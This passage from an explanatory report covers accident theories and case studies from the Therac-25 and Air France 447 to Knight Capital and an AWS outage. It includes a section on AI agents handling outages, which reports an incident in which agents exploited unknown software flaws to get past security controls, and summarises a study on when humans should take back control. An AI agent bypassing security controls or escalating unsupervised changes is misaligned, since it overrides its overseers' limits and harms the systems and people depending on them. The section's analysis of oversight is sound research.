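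Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that these habits explain the good records. The researchers who studied these organisations chose them because they were safe, so they could not tell whether unsafe ones had the same habits. They also watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence. A sailor can safely stop a landing because there is usually little other traffic around a carrier. But at a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

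Another reason air traffic control is a poor counterexample to Perrow is that its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, as Leveson and colleagues point out. The designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting a mistake. If loose coupling is why air traffic control is safe, it supports Perrow's view of coupling. A better way to test the high-reliability theory would be to record the habits of many similar organisations in advance and then count their accidents. If organisations with the recommended habits had no fewer accidents than the rest, the theory would be wrong.

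Perrow's theory is also hard to test. He admitted that he may have used an industry's accident rate to help judge how complex and tightly coupled it was, and saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity". Leveson and her colleagues object that his grid does not match the accident record. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners crash very rarely, while mining, refineries and chemical plants have had many accidents.

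This objection has two weaknesses. Perrow's theory predicts system accidents, and most mine accidents may be ordinary ones. The critics also count chemical plants as manufacturing, which belongs in the safest corner of the grid, whereas Perrow lists them separately, in the most dangerous one. Their better point is that an industry is the wrong thing to classify, because two plants in the same industry can have very different designs.

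A fair test of Perrow's theory would score plants for complexity and coupling from their designs, before anyone looked at their accident records. If the high-scoring plants had no more system accidents than the others over the same period of operation, Perrow would be wrong. He mentions a study of petrochemical plants by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties and supported his theory. He also reports a contrary result from computers' changeover to the year 2000, when many small systems failed but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

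### Layers of defence

In Perrow's purest cases, nobody has done anything seriously wrong. James Reason, a British psychologist, paid more attention to bad decisions made long before the accident. He summarised his model in *Human error: models and management* (2000), published in the British Medical Journal. An organisation protects itself with several layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and written procedures. Each layer has weaknesses, which Reason compared to the holes in slices of Swiss cheese. The holes open, close and move, and harm gets through when holes in every layer briefly line up.

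Some holes come from active failures, which are mistakes by the people at the controls. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers leave in the system, where they may have no effect for years. At Three Mile Island, cutting the emergency water was an active failure. The misleading valve indicator and the memo that nobody acted on were latent conditions.

Layers are a form of redundancy, so they too protect best when they fail independently. If a plant has three independent layers and each misses one fault in 100, one fault in a million gets through. Now suppose that the same manager pays for all three, and in one week out of ten a staff shortage makes each layer miss one fault in ten. In those weeks, one fault in 1,000 gets through, which raises the average over all weeks to about one in 10,000. An analyst who multiplied together the three layers'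 average miss rates, 1.9% each, would get about one in 146,000 and underestimate the danger nearly fifteenfold. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several safeguards they had counted as independent.

Automation can also make layers of defence depend on one another. The operator backs up the automatic controller but, if Bainbridge is right, this layer gets weaker as the controller gets better. Something similar happened with the space shuttle Challenger. The joints in its booster rockets had a second rubber seal in case the first failed, and Leveson and her colleagues say this made the decision-makers more confident about launching in cold weather. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

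Investigators can nearly always find weaknesses in a plant's defences after an accident, but they seldom look for them in plants that have not had one. Auditors could count the weaknesses in many plants and then record which plants have accidents. If plants with many weaknesses had no more accidents than plants with few, Reason's model would be no use for prevention.

The Swiss cheese model also fits accidents badly when no component has failed. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, they produced a spurious signal, as engineers had expected. The software mistook the signal for a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their specifications. If the missing check between them counts as a hole, then so does every cause of every accident, and the model can't be wrong. Leveson developed a different accident model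 for such cases, based on control instead of failure.

### Drifting towards the limit

Reason's model doesn't explain why holes should appear in several layers at about the same time. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen suggested a reason in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He described work as moving within three limits. The organisation goes out of business beyond the first, staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third.

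Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by asking for more output at lower cost, and workers try to avoid overload by finding easier ways to do things. *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a post on the software blog Surfing Complexity, explains that both pressures move the work towards the safety limit, and that nobody knows exactly where it is.

Each step can look sensible. A crew skips a ten-minute check, nothing happens, and soon every crew skips it. After 100 skipped checks without an accident, the practice seems safe, but 100 is too few to rule out a rare accident. Work also does not become dangerous at the point where someone breaks a rule. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of Rasmussen's paper, reports his view that people never follow rules to the letter. It is therefore easy, after an accident, to find someone who broke a rule and blame them.

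Perrow found signs of this at Three Mile Island, where he says staff had taken three backup water pumps out of service two weeks before the accident, against federal rules. Managers can apply the pressure without mentioning safety. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station.

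The people involved may also be unable to see how their decisions affect one another. Rasmussen analysed the 1987 ferry disaster at Zeebrugge, Belgium. According to Leveson and her colleagues, different people had decided on the design of the ship and the harbour, the handling of cargo and passengers, and the timetable. Each decision could be reasonable on its own, and nobody knew how it would interact with the others.

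Rasmussen's theory suggests that automation may make work safer only for a time. Suppose a new controller halves the work of running a plant. With the same staff, the operators have more time to deal with trouble. If the company then uses that time to increase output, by giving each operator a second plant to watch, the work moves back towards the safety limit on the diagram, although nobody decided to accept more danger.

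Researchers could look for drift by tracking skipped checks, overdue repairs and staffing for several years, even without knowing where the safety limit is. Rasmussen would be wrong if these stayed steady while budgets tightened, or if they worsened just as fast where there was no pressure. His theory also has to account for civil aviation, where Perrow acknowledges that the accident rate has fallen despite strong competition. Regulators and investigators presumably push work back from the limit, but the diagram doesn't show whether their influence will outweigh the pressure toward it.

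### AI agents that repair software

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call for when the services break. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, proposes that AI agents should respond first and page a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Lorin Hochstein, who writes Surfing Complexity, expects some teams to try this and the agents to succeed in many cases. But in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), he also predicts a new kind of failure.

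The agents can repair faults only if they are allowed to change the system without asking. Eventually they will meet a fault they cannot handle. Tane assumes they will then call a person, but Hochstein worries that they will try to fix it and make it worse, perhaps several times. The people who eventually step in would then face a fault that was already too complex for the agents, plus all the changes the agents had made. They may also have to work against agents that are still making changes.

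For example, suppose a shop's website is slow because its database is overloaded. An agent restarts all the web servers, which reconnect at the same moment and overload the database further. It then adds more servers, which add to the load. In Perrow's terms, the agent is a safeguard that adds complexity. An engineer who arrives now has to work out which symptoms come from the original fault and which from the repairs. Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator had the same difficulty telling the original fault from the effects of his own corrections.

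Hochstein draws on an OpenAI talk about an incident in which the company's agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls and finish their task. He thinks a colleague who did this would seem unreasonable, and that more capable agents will be harder to predict. The incident is evidence that agents can act unexpectedly, but it doesn't establish how often they make an outage worse.

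"One day" also sets no deadline, so a year without such an incident would not refute him. Showing that people take longer to fix outages after a company brings in agents would not be enough to prove him right, because the average can rise without any outage becoming longer. Suppose that, of 100 outages, 90 take people ten minutes each and ten take three hours each, for an average of 27 minutes. If agents then fix all the short ones, the average for outages that people handle rises to three hours.

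A fair comparison would randomly assign outages of the same kind either to agents first or to people from the start. If people repaired the outages that agents passed on at least as quickly as similar ones they had handled from the start, Hochstein's worry would have little support. The comparison would need many serious outages, because he is worried about rare ones.

### A model of when to take back control

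Constantly watching an agent uses up much of the time it was supposed to save. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats its title question as a problem of balancing costs. In its model, either a person directs a project with an AI's help and chooses how carefully to check the work, or the AI works alone, which is cheaper but less reliable.

The model's central assumption is that errors breed errors. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the result may then mislead it again. Yan and colleagues describe this with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. With one kind of error, the rate at time *t* is

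λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *t*ₖ)

where μ is the background rate, the sum runs over all earlier errors, *t*ₖ is the time of each one, and φ is the extra risk it adds, which fades with time. The full model has two kinds of error, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and each can lead to the other.

If each error directly causes *n* more on average, and *n* is below 1, one original error leads to a total of 1 + *n* + *n*² + … = 1/(1 − *n*) errors, including the original. The total is two when *n* is 0.5 and ten when *n* is 0.9. Checking that lowers *n* from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the total from ten to five, so a little checking can prevent many errors when they spread easily. In their simulations, Yan and colleagues assumed that checking reduces this spread but does not change the background rate.

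Yan and colleagues first examined whether past errors help to predict later ones. They fitted their model to records of coding agents at work and tried it on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 errors. It predicted the errors better than a similar model that ignored past errors, and it also did better on a second set of records, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. They call these analyses exploratory, and the labels for the coding errors are provisional. The results also do not prove that one error causes the next, because a hard part of a task can produce several unrelated errors in a row.

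Next they used a simulated project to train a program, by trial and error, to decide when to switch control. It learned to take control back more urgently after a run of errors and to return it after a quiet period. Its score, where higher was better, combined the project's quality with penalties for running it, checking, switching and instability. The program scored −93.6 when the AI started in charge, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout, and −94.7 when the person started in charge, compared with −96.0 for permanent human control. Permanent human control produced the best final quality, but its penalties were too large for it to get the best score.

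The best policy depends heavily on the assumed costs and risks. Yan and colleagues varied how likely one error was to set off others. When the model started under AI control, the person was in charge for 0.9% of the time at half the standard likelihood, 46.4% at the standard and 73.6% at one and a half times the standard. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below the standard to 25% above it cut the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A company that followed the model would thus hand over more control simply because its staff became more expensive, the kind of pressure Rasmussen described.

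The model assumes that the supervisor learns of errors in time, and the failure to do so was one of the things that went wrong at Three Mile Island. It also provides no way to take over instantly. The program sets only the probability of a switch, so if switches happen every ten minutes on average, there is a 37% chance of still waiting after ten minutes. Yan and colleagues say that emergencies may need a separate override. The model also assumes that the person stays just as capable after a long period of AI control. If Bainbridge is right, some takeovers would be worthwhile purely for practice, a benefit the model leaves out.

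Earlier experiments give mixed support to the idea that early errors cause later ones. Yan and colleagues cite one in which inserting mistakes into a language model's earlier steps made it less accurate later. The effect did not appear in versions of the models that reasoned before answering. In another study, false statements faded as they passed between agents. A direct test would be to correct a randomly chosen half of an agent's early mistakes and count the later mistakes. If the corrections did not reduce later mistakes, a run of errors would be a much weaker reason to take back control.

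## Accident investigations: aircraft, cars and medical machines

Investigators work back from a single accident to its causes, so their reports are a good place to look for the effects that Bainbridge, Perrow and Reason described. Four well-documented cases involve a cancer-treatment machine, an airliner whose autopilot switched itself off, a new model of airliner whose software pushed the nose down, and a self-driving test car.

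### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times as strong, because a filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on while the target and filter were out of the way, it would hit the patient directly.

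The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off unless everything was in position. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave much of this work to software in the later Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all the hardware. One programmer wrote the software over several years, and it included routines from older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors because it assumed that testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion without justifying the figure.

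Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiation therapy machines gave six patients massive overdoses. The best understood of these accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, an easy mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return to accept the other entries and started the beam. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, along with a reading that the patient had received far too little radiation. She pressed P to proceed, as she normally did after a pause.

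The patient felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, but later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the accident.

Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also received an overdose and died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with her until they could reproduce the message by typing fast. The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam. If an operator changed the treatment and returned to the bottom of the screen within that time, the part of the program that set the beam did not register the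 change, but another part still moved the turntable. The strong beam meant for making X-rays then came on with the turntable set for electrons, so it hit the patient without passing through the target or the filter. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until Hager told them to type faster. Operators typed faster as they gained experience and so became more likely to trigger the fault, which testers new to the machine could easily have missed.

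The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation centre, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses as often as three times a week when new students were learning to use it, then ran for months without trouble. He traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The machine's years of safe use were evidence about the software and the circuits together. AECL reused the software in the Therac-25 without all of the circuits, relying on software for protection instead.

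AECL also made later accidents harder to recognise. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch on the turntable, modified it, and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn that December, the hospital staff considered her chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed her heating pad. AECL told them that an overdose was impossible and that it knew of no similar injuries. The staff later wrote that AECL's safety figure was one reason they had not suspected the machine.

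The operators had their own reasons to trust the machine. One had learned in training that it had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. She testified that she had become insensitive to its constant error messages, which rarely involved patient safety. At another clinic, the machine reported about 40 dose faults on some days.

The last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different software error. AECL eventually made more than 20 changes, including hardware safeguards. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, and she and Turner had to work from lawsuits and regulators' files. They concluded that AECL's basic mistakes were poor software engineering and a design that relied on software for safety, and that fixing one bug at a time would not have made the machine safe.

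### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot was steering, and another automatic system controlled the engines. The flight-control computers normally stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft, which means raising the nose so far that the wings no longer hold it up. These systems depend on airspeed measurements from small tubes called pitot probes. If the measurements disagree, the autopilot disconnects and the aircraft loses some of its protection against stalling. The designers assumed that the pilots would then fly by hand until the measurements recovered.

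France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders, which searchers found on the ocean floor two years later. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected and the copilot in the right-hand seat took over. He moved the controls from side to side as far as they would go and raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The other copilot asked him several times to descend. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the copilot at the controls kept raising the nose.

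By then the aircraft was flying so slowly, and at such a steep angle to the air, that the speed measurements became invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which is how a pilot recovers from a stall, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. A pilot relying on the warning would therefore have had a reason to stop lowering the nose. Nobody can know whether the copilot reasoned this way. The recording ends four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

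The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds at first, and about a minute after the disconnect all three displays agreed, so the brief loss of airspeed data did less damage than the crew's response to it. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's conclusion that the accident resulted from a succession of events, beginning with probes that had probably iced up and control inputs that "destabilized the flight path". Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that the BEA linked almost all of these events to the crew's training and expectations.

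The BEA found much better evidence of surprise and confusion in this accident than of the gradual loss of a skill, although many people cite the accident as an example of skill decay. The copilot at the controls had made one landing in the previous 30 days. His colleague had not landed an A330 for more than two months before the trip, and flew the outward leg partly to keep his qualification up to date. But landings are a poor measure of whether a pilot can fly by hand at 35,000 feet, and nobody had tested either man's ability to do that before the accident. All three pilots had practised an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous year or so.

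### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had to deal with an automatic system that kept working when they needed it to stop. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, explains that Boeing added software called MCAS so that the new model would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was pointing too high. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down, using data from a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

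Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, the pilots would recognise the problem immediately and correct it with the ordinary controls. *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators, who wrote that Boeing assumed the correction would "not require exceptional piloting skill or strength". In 2020 the US House of Representatives' transport committee reported that federal guidance allowed pilots four seconds to respond. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

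On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, and all 189 people on board died. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) traces the accident to a faulty angle sensor that mechanics had recently installed. The pilots on the previous flight had similar trouble but landed safely. They described the defect incompletely, and nobody repaired it. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings to MCAS, an automated system that Boeing had not told pilots about, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Near the end the first officer was pulling back on the control column with 103 pounds (about 47 kg) of force.

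The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive telling pilots what to do, but let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing a further 157 people (AirInsight, 2019). These pilots had the directive, but it did not make up for the aircraft's design. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, they cut the power to the motor that moves the tail but could not then move it by hand, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more before the crash.

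Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on Boeing's design, its certification, the airline's maintenance and mistakes by the crew. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, told the Los Angeles Times (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019) that the report confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had failed to catch this.

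### The test car in Tempe

Uber was testing its self-driving software in modified Volvos on public roads. On routes the company had mapped, the software did all the driving while an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline of the crash to a fraction of a second.

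The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph. Even within Uber's limits on how hard the software could brake, the car could have stopped in less than half that distance. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. At each switch it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

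The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

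The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in about the last three minutes. Her last look down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. When police repeated the drive under the same lighting, an officer in the driver's seat could see a person in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

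The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority, and both systems then ran together.

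Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then installed a tablet that made the recording easier, gave both jobs to one person, and used the change to put more cars on the road. Rasmussen had described this kind of pressure for efficiency. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the video. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of protection against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight.

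Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times by then. Under the rule of three, that many trips without a death would rule out only a rate above about one death in 17,000 trips, a very weak guarantee for an 11-mile drive.

### What broke and what worked as specified

The cases differ in how much broke. The table also shows which of the three ways trouble built up in each case: through repetition, through a chain of events, or through a decline in people's ability to notice trouble and recover from it.

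| Case | What broke or contained an error | What worked as specified | How trouble accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Software; the video and intercom at Tyler | The P key, which let operators continue after a pause | Repetition; decline in attention |
| Air France 447 | Speed measurements, briefly | The disconnection of the autopilot | Chain of events; possibly decline in skill |
| 737 MAX | Angle sensor | MCAS, given false data | Chain of events; repetition across a fleet |
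| Tempe | No part of the car | The one-second wait; the switching off of Volvo's brakes | Decline in attention |

The Lion Air aircraft would probably have arrived safely without the faulty sensor, but more reliable parts would have made no difference in Tempe, because the car did what Uber had designed it to do. Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 accidents unusual because they involved coding errors. In most accidents involving computers, they write, the program does what its specification requires and the specification is wrong, often because it leaves out some situation. Uber's software is an example, because it made no provision for people crossing away from crosswalks.

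The flaws in the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX differed in how easily they could cause repeated accidents. The cancer centre in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before an operator made a correction quickly enough to trigger a fatal overdose. Boeing had built the same dependence on one sensor into every 737 MAX, so another bad sensor on any of them could cause a second crash.

The accident investigations provide limited evidence that operators become less attentive as they get used to automation. An operator involved in one of the Therac-25 overdoses testified that harmless faults had dulled her attention. This is direct evidence, but she was recalling it after an accident. Video from the Tempe crash showed exactly when the operator looked away, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had driven the route 73 times with the software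 in control. But the NTSB did not compare her attention in her first week with her attention months later, and people also look at their phones in cars without automation.

In every case a person was the last layer of defence, and the design made that person's job harder. The Therac-25 indicated an underdose when it had given an overdose. The stall warning on Air France 447 stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, Boeing had not told the Lion Air pilots about MCAS, and Uber's car sounded an alert only a fifth of a second before the impact. These cases fit Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people the hardest part of the job. However, writers on automation often cite these four accidents partly because they fit that argument so well, which means the accidents cannot show how common the pattern is.

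### Accidents that did not happen

In testimony to the US Senate about the Tempe crash, the NTSB pointed out that 36,560 people had died on American roads in 2018, that most of these deaths involved human error, and that automation could reduce them significantly. But when a car brakes in time for a pedestrian, probably nobody will write a report about it. To compare the lives automation saves with the deaths it causes, researchers need accident rates with and without it.

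People's successes leave few records too. If the sensor had been replaced after the earlier Lion Air flight, the only trace of that crew's recovery might have been an incomplete entry in a maintenance log. Many accidents also go unreported. When the Therac-25 began injuring people, American law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. Leveson and Turner cite a study by congressional auditors that found the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

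Without records of ordinary operation, it is hard to tell how much a supposed cause contributed to an accident. The Tempe operator was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, so even if her attention made no difference to safety, there was about a one-in-three chance that she would be looking down at any given moment. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. The test of how far away an attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian is better evidence against her.

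Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, mostly by checking its camera footage after someone had reported a possible violation. Reviewing a random sample of footage from uneventful trips would have shown how often operators looked away and whether they did so more after months in the job, and would have given the company a chance to act before anyone died.

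### Hindsight

Anyone who reads an accident report already knows the outcome. *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reported experiments on how such knowledge affects people's judgement. He gave students short descriptions of events that most of them knew nothing about, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes for each. One group was not told the outcome. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome was the true one, so most of these groups were misinformed. Fischhoff then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

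On average, students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. Reading that the Gurkhas won raised the Gurkhas' estimated chance from 21% to 38%. Across all the events, reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability by about 11 percentage points. It also changed which facts the students thought were relevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read the outcome to answer as if they did not know it, and they still gave it too high a probability.

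The students read short passages, while a professional investigator with a flight recorder has far more evidence. Hindsight can't change the recorder's data on what a pilot did at 2:10:51, but the data give much less protection against hindsight when the investigator asks whether somebody should have seen the accident coming. After the first Therac-25 overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him that it could not. His question sounds like a warning to a reader who knows about the later deaths, but an AECL manager remembered it as one of some "rather odd questions".

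Hindsight also affects which causes seem to matter. In 2022 Ethiopia's final report on the second 737 MAX crash attributed it to MCAS. American investigators who had taken part accepted that MCAS was a cause, but objected that the Ethiopians had said too little about how the crew handled the emergency. The two sides disagreed about how well a crew ought to perform when a badly designed system malfunctions, which the flight data could not settle.

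Documents from before an accident are better evidence of what people could have foreseen than documents written afterwards. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the Therac-25's turntable. In November Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one, and to make the machine stop treatment after a dose-rate fault instead of letting the operator resume by pressing P. AECL had done neither by the following March, when the Tyler operator pressed P. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they met such pedestrians routinely. People at Uber had anticipated this hazard, but the software's designers had not provided for it.

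Even a sound lesson may arrive too late. Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that engineers have less chance to learn from experience when products reach the market in two or three years and may be obsolete in five. By the time the NTSB adopted its Tempe report, 20 months after the crash, Uber had already replaced the one-second wait and the way its software tracked pedestrians. Engineers adopting new technology can also abandon old protections whose purpose they have forgotten. Thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controlled the hardware backups engineers still used.

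## Incident reports: trading systems, cloud services and AI agents

Public bodies such as the NTSB usually investigate when an airliner or a test car kills people, but a company whose trading program or data centre fails usually investigates itself, and outsiders learn what it chooses to publish. These companies can often reconstruct events to the minute because their software records what it does. However, they also want to reassure customers and sometimes fear lawsuits, which may affect what they disclose.

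### Knight Capital

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million on them. Retellings differ on the details. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

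Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. SMARS had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. Power Peg now had no way to stop, which was a latent condition in Reason's terms, but this did no harm for seven years because nobody switched it on.

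In July 2012 Knight's programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would start on 1 August. They intended the code to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. As a result, the setting started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

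When the market opened, the eighth server began trading and continued after the customers' orders were complete, because the part of Knight's system that recorded their completion did not pass this information to SMARS. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 a second.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring tool did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts, lagged behind when trading was heavy and could not stop an order.

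SMARS went on trading while the technology team looked for the fault. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, a natural step when trouble follows an update, but this left all eight servers running Power Peg. Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it, as Hochstein predicts AI agents will do during outages.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the update, or a retest of Power Peg in 2005, could have prevented the loss. Both judgements were made in hindsight, but Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send out mistaken orders. AECL had taken a similar approach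 with the Therac-25, fixing one suspected fault at a time.

Much of the damage at Knight resulted from the speed of the trading. A clerk making one unwanted trade every ten seconds would have made 270 in the same 45 minutes, and a colleague might have questioned them. Knight's orders reached the market too quickly for people to find the fault in time, so only an automatic limit could have stopped the trading early. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of the strategies that one of its trading groups used, but none for SMARS, the order router that sent the unwanted orders.

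In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's orders made up more than half the trading. Some investors with no connection to Knight got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones. Merton would have counted the better prices as unintended consequences too.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage, and many well-known websites and apps run on it. Its largest group of data centres, in northern Virginia, had problems from just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces them to a fault in a program that manages network addresses.

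DynamoDB is a database that AWS sells to customers and uses in its own services. Other programs find it through DNS, a system that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB has so many machines that AWS automated updates to their addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly produced a list of addresses, which AWS calls a plan. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, each applied the latest plan. AWS ran the copies in separate locations so that the work would continue if one failed.

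That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had already applied a much newer plan there. The slow Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second Enactor then cleaned up by deleting plans that were long out of date, including the one the slow Enactor had just applied. DynamoDB's main address no longer led to any server, and the deletion left the records in a state that none of the three Enactors could repair.

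Each Enactor carried out its steps in the intended order, but the fault came from how the copies interacted. Perrow's warning that safeguards bring new interactions fits this case well. A single copy would have avoided this fault, but it would have been a single point of failure. A check immediately before overwriting would have kept the redundancy and caught the old plan.

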